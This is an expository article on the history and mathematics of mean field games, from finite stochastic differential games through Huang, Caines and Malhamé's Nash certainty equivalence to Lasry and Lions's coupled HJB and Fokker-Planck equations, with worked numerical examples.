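# Mean field games: the large-population limit of games between noisy, strategic players

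## Games with many noisy players before 2003

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of similar players. Each player controls a quantity that is also subject to chance, and the player's cost depends on how all the other players are distributed. The players may be pedestrians in a station, firms with stocks to sell, or households heating their homes. Because nobody can follow thousands of players one by one, the theory replaces the crowd with a single density and studies one typical player who faces it. Two groups developed this idea independently between 2003 and 2007: Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, who came from engineering, and the French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions. Lasry and Lions named it by analogy with physics, where a "mean field" is the averaged effect of many particles on any one of them.

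Mean field game theory combined older ideas from the control of noisy systems, game theory, and the physics of large numbers of particles. These ideas are all easiest to see in a game with a finite number of players.

### The state, the crowd and the cost

Take N players, numbered i = 1 to N. The *state* of player i, written Xⁱ, is the quantity that the player steers. It may be a position in space, and Ullmo, Swiecicki and Gobron (2018), in *Quadratic mean field games*, also mention the resources of a company and the temperature of a house in a network of heaters. In the basic model the state follows a *controlled Langevin equation*:

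dXⁱ = αⁱ dt + σ dWⁱ

The left side is the change in the state over a very short time dt. The player determines the term αⁱ dt by choosing the *control* αⁱ, which here is the velocity. In a variant of the model, players choose their acceleration instead. The other term is noise. Wⁱ is a Brownian motion, the mathematical form of a random walk with tiny and very frequent steps, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Over a time t, the noise alone shifts the state by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ√t.

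Suppose a walker heads for a door at 1 metre per second, with σ = 0.5 in units of metres and seconds. After 100 seconds the walker has moved 100 metres, give or take 5. But over a hundredth of a second, the intended step is 1 centimetre and the typical jitter is 5. The players' noises are independent, so no random shock affects everyone at once.

To describe the crowd, put a weight of 1/N on the state of each player. The result is the *empirical density*,

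m(t,x) = (1/N) Σⱼ δ(x − Xʲ(t)),

where δ(x − Xʲ) stands for a unit of mass sitting exactly at Xʲ. The density records how many players are where, but not who they are. Player 7 and player 12 can swap places without changing it.

A density can safely replace a list of N states only if no single player matters much. Cardaliaguet (2021) makes this precise in *A short course on Mean field games*. Suppose a cost stays the same when the players swap labels, and moving any one player changes it by at most a constant divided by N. As N grows, such costs converge, at least along a subsequence, to a continuous function of the distribution. A cost that depends on the distance of the farthest player doesn't meet the second condition, because moving that one player can change it a lot however large N is.

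Each player wants to keep a total cost low over a period from 0 to T, the *horizon*. The total, or *cost functional*, is

Jⁱ = E [ ∫₀ᵀ ( L(Xⁱ, αⁱ) + F(Xⁱ, m) ) dt + G(Xⁱ(T), m(T)) ].

The control cost L measures effort and is very often ½|α|², so doubling the speed quadruples the cost per second. The population cost F depends on the player's position and on how the crowd is distributed at that moment. The final cost G is added once, at time T. The symbol E means an average over all possible outcomes of the noise, since a player must choose a strategy before knowing how the noise will turn out. The players are identical in that they share the same L, F, G and σ, and they differ only in where they start and in the noise that affects them.

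Walkers who dislike crowds can be modelled with the population cost F(x,m) = c·m(x) + U(x), where c·m(x), with c positive, is the nuisance of other people at x and U(x) is the unattractiveness of the place itself. Bonnemain, Gobron and Ullmo (2020) study an equivalent cost in *Schrödinger approach to Mean Field Games with negative coordination*, but write it as a gain and subtract it. With finitely many walkers, the density at an exact point is either zero or infinite, so a finite version of the model has to count the people within some radius instead.

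Suppose a walker has 100 seconds to reach a door 100 metres away, and the control cost is ½α² a second. Ignoring noise, walking straight there at 1 metre a second has a cost of ½ × 100 = 50. If the straight line runs through a crowd for 40 seconds, at a population cost of 0.5 a second, the total rises to 70. A detour of 110 metres around the crowd, at 1.1 metres a second, has a cost of 60.5, so the detour is better. But every other walker can make the same calculation. If most of them take the detour, it fills up, the straight line empties, and the straight line becomes the better route.

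This form of cost leaves out some effects. In a dense crowd, moving fast often becomes harder, which is different from disliking the place. Ullmo and colleagues point out that such congestion needs a term in which the density multiplies the cost of speed, and F alone cannot supply one. In some trading models, a player's cost depends on what the others are doing at that moment as well as on where they are.

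### What counts as a solution

Game theory's standard way to handle the walkers' circular reasoning is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, Jⁱ(s¹, …, sᴺ) ≤ Jⁱ(s¹, …, s, …, sᴺ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s for that player. An equilibrium need not be good for the group, and everyone might be better off if they all changed strategies together.

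John Nash in 1950 and Irving Glicksberg in 1952 proved that, under mild conditions, a game in which all players act once, at the same time, has an equilibrium if players may randomise between actions. Cardaliaguet adds that equilibria without randomising seldom exist, and that a symmetric game always has an equilibrium in which all players use the same randomised strategy.

In a game that unfolds over time, a player may use a *full-state feedback* strategy, a rule αⁱ(t, x¹, …, xᴺ) that sets the player's speed based on the time and the current states of all players. Or the player may use a rule αⁱ(t, xⁱ) that depends only on the time and the player's own state.

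"Changing only one's own strategy" means something different under each kind of rule. Suppose two people are about to meet in a corridor. If both use full-state rules and one steps to the left, the other sees this and moves too, without changing rules. So anyone considering a deviation has to work out how the others will respond, and Cardaliaguet and Porretta, in *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory*, say that playing a Nash equilibrium in general requires this anticipation. If both people look only at their own position, one person's step to the left has no effect on how the other moves.

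Full-state rules are the richer kind, and a small group of players might use them. In a large population, they require each player to track all the others, which Cardaliaguet and Porretta call unrealistic.

### One player against a known crowd

The problem becomes manageable when only one player has a decision to make. If that player has a forecast of the density m(t,x) for every moment up to T and cannot influence it, the player faces an optimal control problem. Methods for solving such problems were well developed long before 2003.

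The main tool is the *value function* u(t,x), the lowest expected future cost for a player who is at x at time t. To find an equation for u, suppose the player holds a speed a for a short time h and plays as well as possible after that. The short stretch costs about (L(x,a) + F(x,m))·h, and the expected cost of the rest is the average of u at time t + h, at the new position x + ah + noise. The value u(t,x) is the smallest total over all choices of a. This is the *principle of dynamic programming*, which says that a player can play optimally by choosing the best action for a moment and then playing optimally from the new position.

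Next, expand u around the point (t,x). The passage of time contributes h·∂ₜu. The chosen movement contributes h·a·∇u, where ∇u is the gradient, the slope of u in each direction. The noise has mean zero, so to first order it contributes nothing on average. But the square of the noise averages σ²h in each direction, which is of the same order as the other terms, and so the curvature of u comes in as h·(σ²/2)·Δu, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives. (Itô's formula is the rigorous form of this step.) Subtract u(t,x) from both sides, divide by h, and let h shrink to zero:

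∂ₜu + (σ²/2)Δu + minₐ [ L(x,a) + a·∇u ] + F(x,m) = 0, with u(T,x) = G(x,m(T)).

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*, or HJB equation. When L = ½|a|² the minimum falls at a = −∇u, and the equation becomes

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2)Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x,m).

The best velocity is therefore −∇u: the player moves in the direction in which future cost falls fastest, and moves faster where it falls more steeply. Since u is known at the final time T, one solves the equation backward from T to 0.

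Cardaliaguet says that this derivation is informal. It assumes that u has the derivatives that appear in it, and value functions often lack them. If the noise acts in every direction and the costs are smooth enough, u is smooth and the argument holds. In that case he also proves the converse, that a player who moves at the speed given by the equation achieves exactly the cost u(t,x). In other cases mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which still uniquely identifies the value function.

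A case with an explicit answer helps here. Let the state be a position on a line, let L = ½α² and F = 0, and let the final cost be G = ½x², so that the player wants to finish near zero. The solution is

u(t,x) = x² / (2(1 + T − t)) + (σ²/2)·ln(1 + T − t),

and the best speed is −x/(1 + T − t). A player at 10 metres with 9 seconds left should walk toward zero at 1 metre a second. Without noise the player would finish at 1 metre, having spent 4.5 on effort and 0.5 on the final cost, which matches the 5 that the first part of the formula gives. The second part is the expected price of being jostled along the way.

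The other half of the calculation concerns the crowd. Suppose that a great many players, each with independent noise, all move at the speed α(t,x) that the value function prescribes. How does their density change? Choose any smooth function φ(x) that vanishes far away, and follow its average over the players, ∫φ m dx. The same expansion as before shows that this average changes at the rate ∫( α·∇φ + (σ²/2)Δφ ) m dx. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ onto m. Since the result holds for every φ, the density itself must satisfy

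∂ₜm + ∇·(mα) − (σ²/2)Δm = 0, with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

This is the *Fokker-Planck equation*. The middle term moves the players at their chosen speed, and the last term spreads them out, as heat spreads in a metal bar. The density is known at the start, so one solves the equation forward in time.

Suppose the players in the example start with a mean position of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 5, with T = 9 and σ = 0.5. They end with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of about 0.7. These players are not penalized for being near others, so the density does not affect what they do. If F depends on m, the density produced by the Fokker-Planck equation may differ from the forecast used in the HJB equation. Lasry and Lions later coupled the two equations by requiring the density and the forecast to agree.

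### N players at once

With finitely many players and full-state rules, there is no forecast to start from. The cost to player i depends on where all of the players are, so the value function of player i is a function uⁱ(t, x¹, …, xᴺ) of everybody's state. If each state has d dimensions, uⁱ lives in N times d dimensions, plus time. With the control cost ½|α|², the argument of the last section gives one equation for each player:

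−∂ₜuⁱ − (σ²/2) Σⱼ Δⱼuⁱ + ½|∇ᵢuⁱ|² + Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ ∇ⱼuʲ·∇ⱼuⁱ = F(xⁱ, m),

with uⁱ = G(xⁱ, m) at time T. Here ∇ⱼ and Δⱼ are derivatives with respect to the state of player j, and m is the empirical density of x¹, …, xᴺ. The sum of Δⱼ terms is there because everybody's noise affects player i's prospects. In the last sum, −∇ⱼuʲ is the speed that player j will choose, and ∇ⱼuⁱ is the effect on player i of player j's moving. Through that sum every equation contains all the other unknown functions, and none of them can be solved alone.

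Suppose ten players are on a line, each with a grid of 100 possible positions. Storing a single value function at a single moment then takes one number for each combination of positions, or 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ numbers. At eight bytes each, they would fill 800 million terabytes. For one player facing a known crowd, the same grid requires only 100 numbers.

Because the players are identical, one function serves for all ten, and it needs to record only how many of the other nine are at each point, not which ones. This cuts the count sharply, to about 4 × 10¹⁴ values, but storing them would still take thousands of terabytes. With a hundred players, even the reduced count is around 10⁶⁰, so symmetry alone does not make the calculation feasible.

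Ullmo and colleagues write that there is "no hope" of solving such a game beyond a very small number of players. This is fair for games with general costs solved on a grid. But if all the costs are quadratic and the dynamics linear, the value functions are quadratic polynomials, and one only has to solve ordinary differential equations for their coefficients. Outside this well-known exception, more players make the exact problem harder. One would like them to make it easier, because each person ought to matter less in a very large crowd. Economists and physicists had each found a way to make that intuition exact.

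### Traders who do not matter

In economics the idea goes back to the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann. Economists assumed "perfect competition", in which each trader is too small to influence prices, but their models had a finite number of traders. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), Aumann observed that one trader's influence in such a model may be small but cannot be zero. He proposed representing the traders as the points of the interval from 0 to 1. Totals over the market then become integrals, and changing a function at a single point does not change its integral, so one trader's actions have exactly no effect on the totals.

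Aumann's market is a pure exchange, in which each trader t begins with a bundle of goods, has preferences among bundles, and can only trade existing goods. Aumann compared two kinds of settled outcome, the competitive equilibrium and the core. In a *competitive equilibrium*, there are prices at which almost every trader holds the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand. The *core* is the set of distributions that no group of traders could improve on, for all its members, by trading only among themselves. With a continuum of traders, the core consists of exactly the competitive equilibrium distributions. Aumann stressed that this result is false for any finite number of traders, where the core usually contains other distributions as well.

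Aumann argued that a continuum of traders is no stranger than the continuum of particles in fluid mechanics, where nobody would try to describe a flow by solving the equations of motion of each particle. He acknowledged that the idea doesn't suit a trader as large as General Motors. A market with a few such traders needs a mixed model, which combines them with a continuum of small ones.

Aumann's traders bargain or take prices, so his equilibrium is not yet a Nash equilibrium. David Schmeidler extended Nash's concept to this setting in 1973, for situations such as drivers choosing among several roads, where no single driver affects traffic but many drivers together do. If F(x,m) is the cost of action x when the players' actions have the distribution m, then m is an equilibrium when every player's action minimizes F(·,m). Cardaliaguet proves that equilibria of games with N players approach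 this condition as N grows. He also proves, conversely, that if the players of a large finite game all draw their actions from such an m, none of them can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

In one of his formal examples, each player chooses a position x and incurs a cost of x²/2 for its distance from the centre plus log m(x) for crowding, where m is the density of players. In equilibrium the total cost must be the same wherever there are players, because otherwise some would move. So log m(x) equals a constant minus x²/2, which means the players' positions follow a normal distribution.

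In Aumann's and Schmeidler's models, the players choose only once. They have no state that changes over time or is disturbed by noise, and they don't have to predict where the crowd will be later. In the 1990s, Rao Aiyagari, and Per Krusell with Anthony Smith, built economic models in which a great many households with individual luck save and spend over time. Cardaliaguet and Porretta count these "heterogeneous agent models", which are often in discrete time, as close relatives of mean field games. The models were developed in macroeconomics, separately from the general theory in continuous time.

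### Particles that do not choose

Physicists' models of many particles included time and noise from the beginning. The mathematician Mark Kac, working on random models of a gas, asked how an equation for one typical molecule could describe a huge number of colliding molecules. The answer depends on whether the molecules are nearly independent of one another. Kac called this near-independence "chaos", and its persistence over time is called the *propagation of chaos*. *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* recounts how Henry McKean extended the idea in 1966 to particles that diffuse and influence each other. *Propagation of chaos* (Chaintron and Diez, 2022) reviews its use across applied mathematics.

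In McKean's kind of model each of N particles moves according to

dXⁱ = b(Xⁱ, m) dt + σ dWⁱ,

where m is the empirical density of all the particles and b is a fixed rule. This is the players' state equation with b in place of the control. As N grows, each particle behaves more and more like a solution of the *McKean-Vlasov equation*, dY = b(Y, law of Y) dt + σ dW. The equation looks odd at first sight, because the drift of Y depends on the probability distribution of Y itself, which one does not know until one has solved the equation.

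For example, if every particle is drawn toward the average position of all the particles, then b is the average minus x. These pulls sum to zero, so only the noise moves the average, and its displacement after time t has standard deviation σ√(t/N). With σ = 1 and N = 10,000, the average typically moves by about 0.01 in one unit of time. In the limit of infinitely many particles, the average does not move, so each particle is drawn toward a fixed point and the others no longer affect it.

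Cardaliaguet proves the general statement for constant noise by pairing each particle with an imaginary copy. The copy has the same starting point and the same noise, but its drift depends on the limiting distribution instead of the actual particles, so the copies are independent of each other. A particle moves away from its copy partly because the other particles have moved away from theirs, and partly because N independent copies only approximate their common distribution. If b is Lipschitz, meaning that its change is at most a constant times the change in position and distribution, then the expected size of these gaps up to time T is at most a constant times the error of this approximation, which goes to zero by the law of large numbers. The constant depends on T, so the result holds over a fixed period. Researchers are still studying how fast the particles become independent, and Lacker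 (2025), in *Sharp quantitative propagation of chaos*, presented better rates from a method that adds one coordinate at a time.

For a game, though, the difficulty lies in b. The modeller fixes a particle's rule of motion in advance, and it stays the same whatever the particles do. A player's speed, however, is −∇u, where u adds up future costs. It depends on where the crowd is now and where it will be at every moment up to T, which in turn depends on the speeds that all the players choose.

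## Huang, Caines and Malhamé, 2003–2007: best responses to a predicted population

In his doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Stochastic Control for Distributed Systems with Applications to Wireless Communications*, Huang (2003) studied how mobile phones should set their transmitting power. Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé supervised the thesis. In the networks he considered, all phones share one wide frequency band, so each phone's signal interferes with the others. A phone close to the base station can drown out one farther away, and every signal's strength varies at random as people move. Each phone therefore has to keep adjusting its power.

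Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2003), in *Individual and Mass Behaviour in Large Population Stochastic Wireless Power Control Problems*, described phone i by two numbers. One is the attenuation of its signal, which fluctuates randomly and is outside the phone's control. The other is its power, which it raises or lowers at the rate αⁱ. For good reception, the power arriving at the base station from phone i must stay near a fixed multiple of the interference, meaning the background noise plus the average power arriving from the other phones. The phone's cost at each moment is the squared difference between its received power and that target, plus a multiple of (αⁱ)², which penalises abrupt changes. Costs accumulate forever, and a discount rate makes later ones count for less.

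They first looked for the rule that minimises the sum of all the phones' costs. Under that rule, the right adjustment for phone i depends on the power of every phone and the attenuation of every signal. No phone could collect all this information, and in his thesis Huang had found one version of the problem too hard to implement for more than two users. But the other phones affect phone i through a sum of many small random terms, which barely fluctuates when N is large. A phone might therefore replace the sum with a function of time that it works out in advance. They wanted a *decentralised* strategy, one that requires only the player's own state and some statistics about the population.

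### Assume a crowd, then check the assumption

Suppose all players share a forecast of how the population's distribution will change from time 0 to T. The HJB equation gives each player's best response to this forecast, and that response depends only on the time and the player's own state. The Fokker-Planck equation then gives the distribution that these responses produce. The method requires this distribution to match the forecast, since otherwise the players would have responded to an incorrect one.

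Huang, Malhamé and Caines, in *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, call this requirement the *Nash certainty equivalence* principle. In engineering, certainty equivalence means that a controller replaces an uncertain quantity with an estimate and then acts as if the estimate were exact. Here the uncertain quantity is the population's behaviour.

They also warn that the crowd's distribution must stay fixed while a player optimises, because in a large population a player who changes strategy alone barely changes it. In the limit, this distribution equals the distribution of one typical player's state, but that condition is imposed only after the optimisation. Imposing it earlier would let the player count the effect of their strategy on the crowd's distribution, which is a different problem.

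Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2007), in *Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents*, suggest that players can each work out the same forecast if they are rational and assume that everyone else is too. Each player must also know enough about the population, and there must be only one forecast that comes true when everyone responds optimally to it. If there were two, a player could not tell which one the others were using. They add that their theorems do not rely on this explanation.

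### The tracking example

One small game shows every step of the method explicitly. The state is a number with dX = α dt + σ dW, and each player's cost is

J = E ∫₀ᵀ ( ½α² + ½q(X − γz(t))² ) dt,

where z(t) is the mean of the population's states. There is no final cost. The positive number q sets how much distance from the target matters compared with effort. If γ is between 0 and 1, the target γz lies between zero and the population mean, so players would like to be near zero but not too far from everyone else. The players start independently from a distribution with mean z₀. Huang, Caines and Malhamé, in *The Nash Certainty Equivalence Principle and McKean-Vlasov Systems*, solve a family of games that includes this one, but with a starting mean of zero, in which case the mean here would simply stay at zero.

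Only the mean of the population matters to a player, so a forecast is just a function of time. Call the forecast ẑ(t). The HJB equation is

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2)∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓu)² = ½q(x − γẑ)², with u(T,x) = 0.

Since the cost is quadratic in x, try a quadratic value function u = ½Π(t)x² + s(t)x + c(t). Substitute it and compare the terms in x², the terms in x, and the terms without x:

Π′ = Π² − q, with Π(T) = 0,

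s′ = Πs + qγẑ, with s(T) = 0,

c′ = ½s² − ½σ²Π − ½qγ²ẑ², with c(T) = 0.

The equation for Π, a *Riccati equation*, does not contain the forecast. Its solution is Π(t) = √q·tanh(√q(T − t)). The equation for s does contain the forecast, and one solves it backward from T, so s(t) depends on ẑ at all times from t to T. The best speed is

α = −∂ₓu = −Π(t)x − s(t),

which is linear in the player's own state, with an offset s that reflects where the crowd is going.

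Now let everyone use this rule and take the average. The noise averages to zero, which leaves z′ = −Πz − s for the mean that the players actually produce. Differentiate once more and substitute the equations for Π′, s′ and z′:

z″ = −Π′z − Πz′ − s′ = (q − Π²)z + Π(Πz + s) − Πs − qγẑ = q(z − γẑ).

The starting condition is z(0) = z₀. At the final time Π and s are both zero, so z′(T) = 0: with no time left, effort has no benefit, and the players stop steering. The last step is to require that the forecast be right. Setting ẑ = z gives

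z″ = q(1 − γ)z, with z(0) = z₀ and z′(T) = 0.

For γ below 1, write k² = q(1 − γ). The solutions of the equation are combinations of cosh(k(T − t)) and sinh(k(T − t)). The condition at T rules out the sinh, and the condition at 0 fixes the size of the cosh:

z(t) = z₀ · cosh(k(T − t)) / cosh(kT).

(For γ above 1 the right-hand side of the equation changes sign, and the solution can break down.)

With q = 1, γ = 0.5 and T = 2, k is about 0.71 and the mean ends at z₀/cosh(1.41), or about 0.46 z₀. If the players ignored each other (γ = 0), the mean would end at about 0.27 z₀, so the wish to stay near the others slows everyone's return to zero.

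Putting the solution back into the rule for the speed gives a simple strategy:

α = z′(t) − Π(t)(x − z(t)).

Each player moves at the speed of the crowd's mean and also corrects part of their own distance from it. With the numbers above, a player who starts at the mean moves toward zero at a speed of 0.63 z₀, and a player who starts one unit farther from zero moves faster by 0.96. To apply the rule, a player needs their own state, z₀, q, γ, T and the current time, but not the state of any other individual.

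Only the mean of the distribution had to agree with a forecast, and the rest follows from the same rule. A player's distance from the mean shrinks at the rate Π, while the noise keeps adding to it. If the starting distribution is normal with variance V₀, it stays normal, and in this example its variance at time 2 is about 0.07V₀ + 0.96σ².

Players who think only of themselves work harder than is worthwhile for the group. A single player who moves inward by one unit, while everyone else stays put, closes the gap to the target by a full unit. When the whole crowd moves inward by one unit, the target also moves inward by γ, so the gap closes by only 1 − γ. If a planner chose one rule for everybody, the mean would satisfy z″ = q(1 − γ)²z and end at 0.65 z₀ instead of 0.46 z₀. The mean would then contribute 0.190 z₀² to the cost per player, compared with 0.209 z₀² in the game, while individual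 scatter around the mean would contribute the same amount in both. In their 2007 paper, Huang and colleagues calculate a similar difference for a game without a final time. They note that everyone would be better off following the planner, but that the players would have to be restrained from exploiting one another's cooperation.

### The contraction argument

Players could also calculate the consistent forecast by repeated correction before the game starts. Suppose everyone first expects the mean to stay at z₀. In the example, their best responses would bring it down to 0.63 z₀ at time 2. If they all respond to that path, the mean ends at 0.51 z₀, and after one more round at 0.48 z₀. These values converge to 0.46 z₀, the value in the solution.

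In *Large-population cost-coupled LQG problems*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé prove that such rounds converge from any bounded starting forecast in a discounted game of this type with no final time, as long as a certain ratio is below 1. In the tracking example with no final time, that ratio is γ. They also find the path of the mean when all players have the same dynamics. In the tracking example, the mean decays exponentially, at a rate that tends to k as the discount rate goes to zero. The cosh formula also gives the rate k for very large T.

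Most games have no formula for the best response. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, extended the argument to nonlinear games with K classes of players. The classes might be cars and lorries, which respond differently to the same traffic. Player i moves according to

dXⁱ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(Xⁱ, αⁱ, Xʲ) dt + σ dWⁱ,

where the function f depends on the player's class, and pays

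Jⁱ = E ∫₀ᵀ (1/N) Σⱼ L(Xⁱ, αⁱ, Xʲ) dt.

The crowd can affect both a player's motion and the player's cost. Because the running cost L depends jointly on the player's control and the others' states, the model can include congestion, which a separate population cost F(x,m) cannot express. Players belong to K classes, and as N grows, the share in class k tends to a fixed proportion πₖ. A forecast consists of K distributions at each moment, one for each class.

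The method uses two maps. The *best-response map* turns a forecast into strategies by solving one HJB equation per class with the forecast held fixed. The *population map* turns these strategies into distributions by solving K McKean-Vlasov equations, one per class, which are coupled because each class's movement depends on the distributions of all the classes. A forecast is consistent if applying the best-response map and then the population map returns the same forecast.

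To show that there is exactly one such forecast, they measure how sensitive each map is. The distance between two sets of strategies is the largest difference between the controls they prescribe, over all times and states. For two populations, imagine pairing each path in one with a path in the other, as closely as possible. The distance is the average, over the pairs, of the largest gap that opens up between the two paths, with any gap above 1 counted as 1. This is a version of what mathematicians now usually call the Wasserstein distance. They then suppose that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that

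- if two forecasts are a distance D apart, the best responses to them differ by at most c₁D;
- if two sets of strategies differ by E, the populations they produce are at most c₂E apart.

A full round then turns two forecasts a distance D apart into populations at most c₁c₂D apart. If c₁c₂ is below 1, each round brings any two forecasts closer together, so the round is a contraction. The changes from one round to the next shrink at least geometrically, and the rounds converge to a forecast that reproduces itself. With c₁c₂ = 0.5, ten rounds cut an initial error by a factor of about a thousand. This consistent forecast is unique. If there were two, a distance D apart, a round would leave both unchanged but also bring them to within c₁c₂D of each other, which is possible only if D = 0.

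In the tracking example, one can compute the contraction factor directly. If two forecasts differ by d̂(t), the resulting means differ by a function d(t) that satisfies d″ = q(d − γd̂), d(0) = 0 and d′(T) = 0. When γ is between 0 and 1, the worst case is a constant forecast error, and one round multiplies the largest error by at most γ(1 − 1/cosh(√q·T)), which is 0.37 with the numbers above. This factor stays below γ however long the game lasts, so the contraction argument works for every horizon.

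For general games the condition is much more restrictive. The constant c₂ comes from an estimate that can grow exponentially with the horizon, because f can amplify small differences between two populations over time. The theorem also assumes that c₁ exists and that the optimal speed varies smoothly enough with the state. Huang and colleagues checked c₁ only in a simplified model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. There it is small if the coupling between the players is weak, but they acknowledge that general nonlinear models are much harder. In practice the theorem suits games that are short or in which the crowd does not matter very much.

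The condition is also stricter than necessary. The 2004 and 2007 papers give the example of firms that supply the same product and want their output to be proportional to its price. The price falls when average output rises, so each firm wants to produce less when the others produce more. This corresponds to a negative γ in the tracking example. With γ = −3, and q = 1 and T = 2 as before, the equation for the mean still has exactly one solution, z₀·cosh(2(2 − t))/cosh(4). But the rounds of best responses overshoot. If the forecast is too high, everyone cuts back too far, and if it is too low, everyone expands too much. Each round reverses the main part of the error and makes it nearly twice as large. A unique equilibrium can therefore exist even when the players would never find it by repeatedly responding to their last forecast.

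### Back to a finite population

The strategies derived for an infinite population are only approximately optimal in a game with N players, because the actual population never matches the predicted one exactly. They can form an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can lower their cost by more than ε by changing strategy alone.

The 2003 paper contained a first result of this kind for a linear model with quadratic costs. For the phones themselves it was conditional: if a consistent forecast with certain smoothness properties exists, the strategies based on it form an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N. The 2006 paper gave a general theorem. Suppose that N players use the strategies from the limit and one of them switches to another rule that depends on the time and that player's own state. Then the player's cost falls by at most

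a constant × (1/√N + δ_N),

where δ_N is the largest difference between the actual share of a class and the share πₖ in the forecast. With 1,000 players, 1/√N is about 0.032. If the forecast assumed 60% cars and there are really 58%, δ_N is 0.02. The constant depends on the horizon, and the theorem gives no value for it, so the result tells a designer how the gain shrinks with N but not how large it is for a given N.

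The 1/√N comes from an argument that pairs each player with a copy, as in Cardaliaguet's proof for particles. The copies face the forecast instead of the actual crowd, so they are independent of one another, and products of errors from different copies average to zero. The average over N copies therefore differs from its expected value by a random amount with variance of order 1/N, or typical size of order 1/√N. As with the particles, the gap between the real players and their copies is at most a constant times this error over a fixed horizon.

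A player who changes strategy moves the other players by only about 1/N, because one player contributes 1/N to the average that the others experience. The larger error of 1/√N is the random fluctuation of the crowd around its forecast, and it would be there even if nobody deviated.

The proof then compares costs in three steps. The deviator's cost in the real game is within about 1/√N + δ_N of the cost of the same rule against the forecast. No rule does better against the forecast than the limit strategy, because the players chose that strategy to minimize their cost against it. The limit strategy's cost against the forecast is also within about 1/√N + δ_N of its cost in the real game. This argument starts from the limit and works back to finite N. Whether the exact equilibria of N-player games approach the limit is a separate, harder question.

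The theorem covers only deviations by a player who observes only their own state. A player who observes everyone can choose a control that depends on the random fluctuations in the crowd, so the control is no longer independent of the states being averaged. Huang and colleagues could allow such deviations only when f and L are each a product of two factors, one depending on the player's own state and control and the other on the other players' states, plus a term that depends only on the others. They left more general models to future work. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the 2004 and 2007 papers allow deviations that use everyone's state, with a bound that again contains 1/√N and an error for the mix of player types.

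In the tracking example, one can calculate the possible gain directly. Suppose that each player's target depends on the average state of the other N − 1 players, and let ξ be the difference between that average and the forecast z. Then ξ has mean zero and variance V/(N − 1), where V(t) is the variance of one player's state. The other players respond only to their own states, so the deviator cannot affect ξ. Let y be the deviator's displacement from the path they would otherwise have taken. Because the limit strategy is optimal against the forecast, deviating from it raises the expected cost by E∫(½(y′)² + ½qy²) dt, while anticipating ξ lowers it by qγE∫yξ dt.

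If the deviator looks only at their own state, y and ξ are independent, so the gain is zero and deviating can only raise their cost. If the deviator also watches the others, the net gain is at most ½qγ²∫V dt/(N − 1), because γyξ is never more than ½y² + ½γ²ξ². With the numbers used before, N = 101, σ = 1, z₀ = 1 and a starting variance of 1, this bound is about 0.002, compared with a total cost of about 1.35, so even tracking all 100 other players perfectly would lower the total cost by less than 0.2%.

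The gain here is of order 1/N, much smaller than the general bound of 1/√N. The errors in the crowd are of order 1/√N, but their first-order effect on the cost averages to zero, so only their square remains. *Linear quadratic mean field games* (2021) is one of the later works to establish this rate, for decentralised strategies that are O(1/N)-Nash equilibria.

Errors in a player's information have a similar effect. The 2007 paper considers a single player who has slightly wrong statistics about the population while everyone else's are correct, and it bounds the error this causes in that player's forecast of the mean. In the tracking example, a player who expects the mean to stay at z₀ when it will fall to 0.46 z₀ incurs an extra cost of 0.025 z₀². If the forecast error is half as large at every moment, the extra cost is a quarter as large.

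## Lasry and Lions, 2006–2007: the limit of equilibria and the two coupled equations

Huang, Caines and Malhamé started from a game with infinitely many players and showed that its strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the game with N players when N is large. Lasry and Lions instead started from exact Nash equilibria of N-player games and studied their limit as N grows. They published their results in two short notes in French in 2006 and a longer English paper in 2007, which is built around three examples from economics and finance.

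### Players who care about the long run

Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, studied games that never end. Each player minimises the average cost per unit of time,

lim (1/T) E ∫₀ᵀ ( L(Xⁱ, αⁱ) + F(Xⁱ, m) ) dt as T → ∞.

No finite initial period affects this average, so starting positions don't matter and time drops out of the equations. The players move in a box whose opposite sides are joined, so they stay in a bounded region. Each player's motion settles into a steady random pattern, whose density mᵢ(x) gives the fraction of time that player i spends near x.

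The players influence each other only through the cost F. Nobody's motion depends on anybody else's, and each player uses a rule based on their own position. Their positions are therefore independent, and player i meets the others as N − 1 independent random draws from the densities mⱼ. The average of F over those draws is an ordinary function of x, which we can call Vᵢ(x). Player i then has a one-person problem:

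−(σ²/2)Δuᵢ + H(x,∇uᵢ) + λᵢ = Vᵢ(x),

−(σ²/2)Δmᵢ − ∇·(mᵢ ∇ₚH(x,∇uᵢ)) = 0.

The number λᵢ is player i's average cost at equilibrium. The function H is the *Hamiltonian*, H(x,p) = maxₐ(−a·p − L(x,a)), which replaces the minimisation in the HJB equation. For L = ½|a|² it is ½|p|². The game thus reduces to N pairs of equations in d dimensions, which are much easier to handle than N equations in Nd dimensions.

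To get from N pairs to one, Lasry and Lions needed three facts. The solutions stay within fixed bounds however large N is, so one can always pick out a sequence of games along which they converge. Next, any two players face almost the same crowd. Player 7's crowd contains player 12 and not player 7, and for player 12 it is the reverse, but the other members are the same. In a hall 100 metres across with 1,001 players, the two crowds differ by one person in 1,000, who is at most 100 metres out of place, or 0.1 metres per head. So V₇ and V₁₂ are nearly equal, and hence so are the two players' value functions and densities. Finally, by the law of large numbers, averaging F over many independent draws from nearly equal densities gives nearly F(x,m). In the limit one pair remains:

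−(σ²/2)Δu + H(x,∇u) + λ = F(x,m),

−(σ²/2)Δm − ∇·(m ∇ₚH(x,∇u)) = 0.

The note only outlined this proof, and other mathematicians later wrote it out in full. Lasry and Lions also described what happens to the pair as the noise goes to zero.

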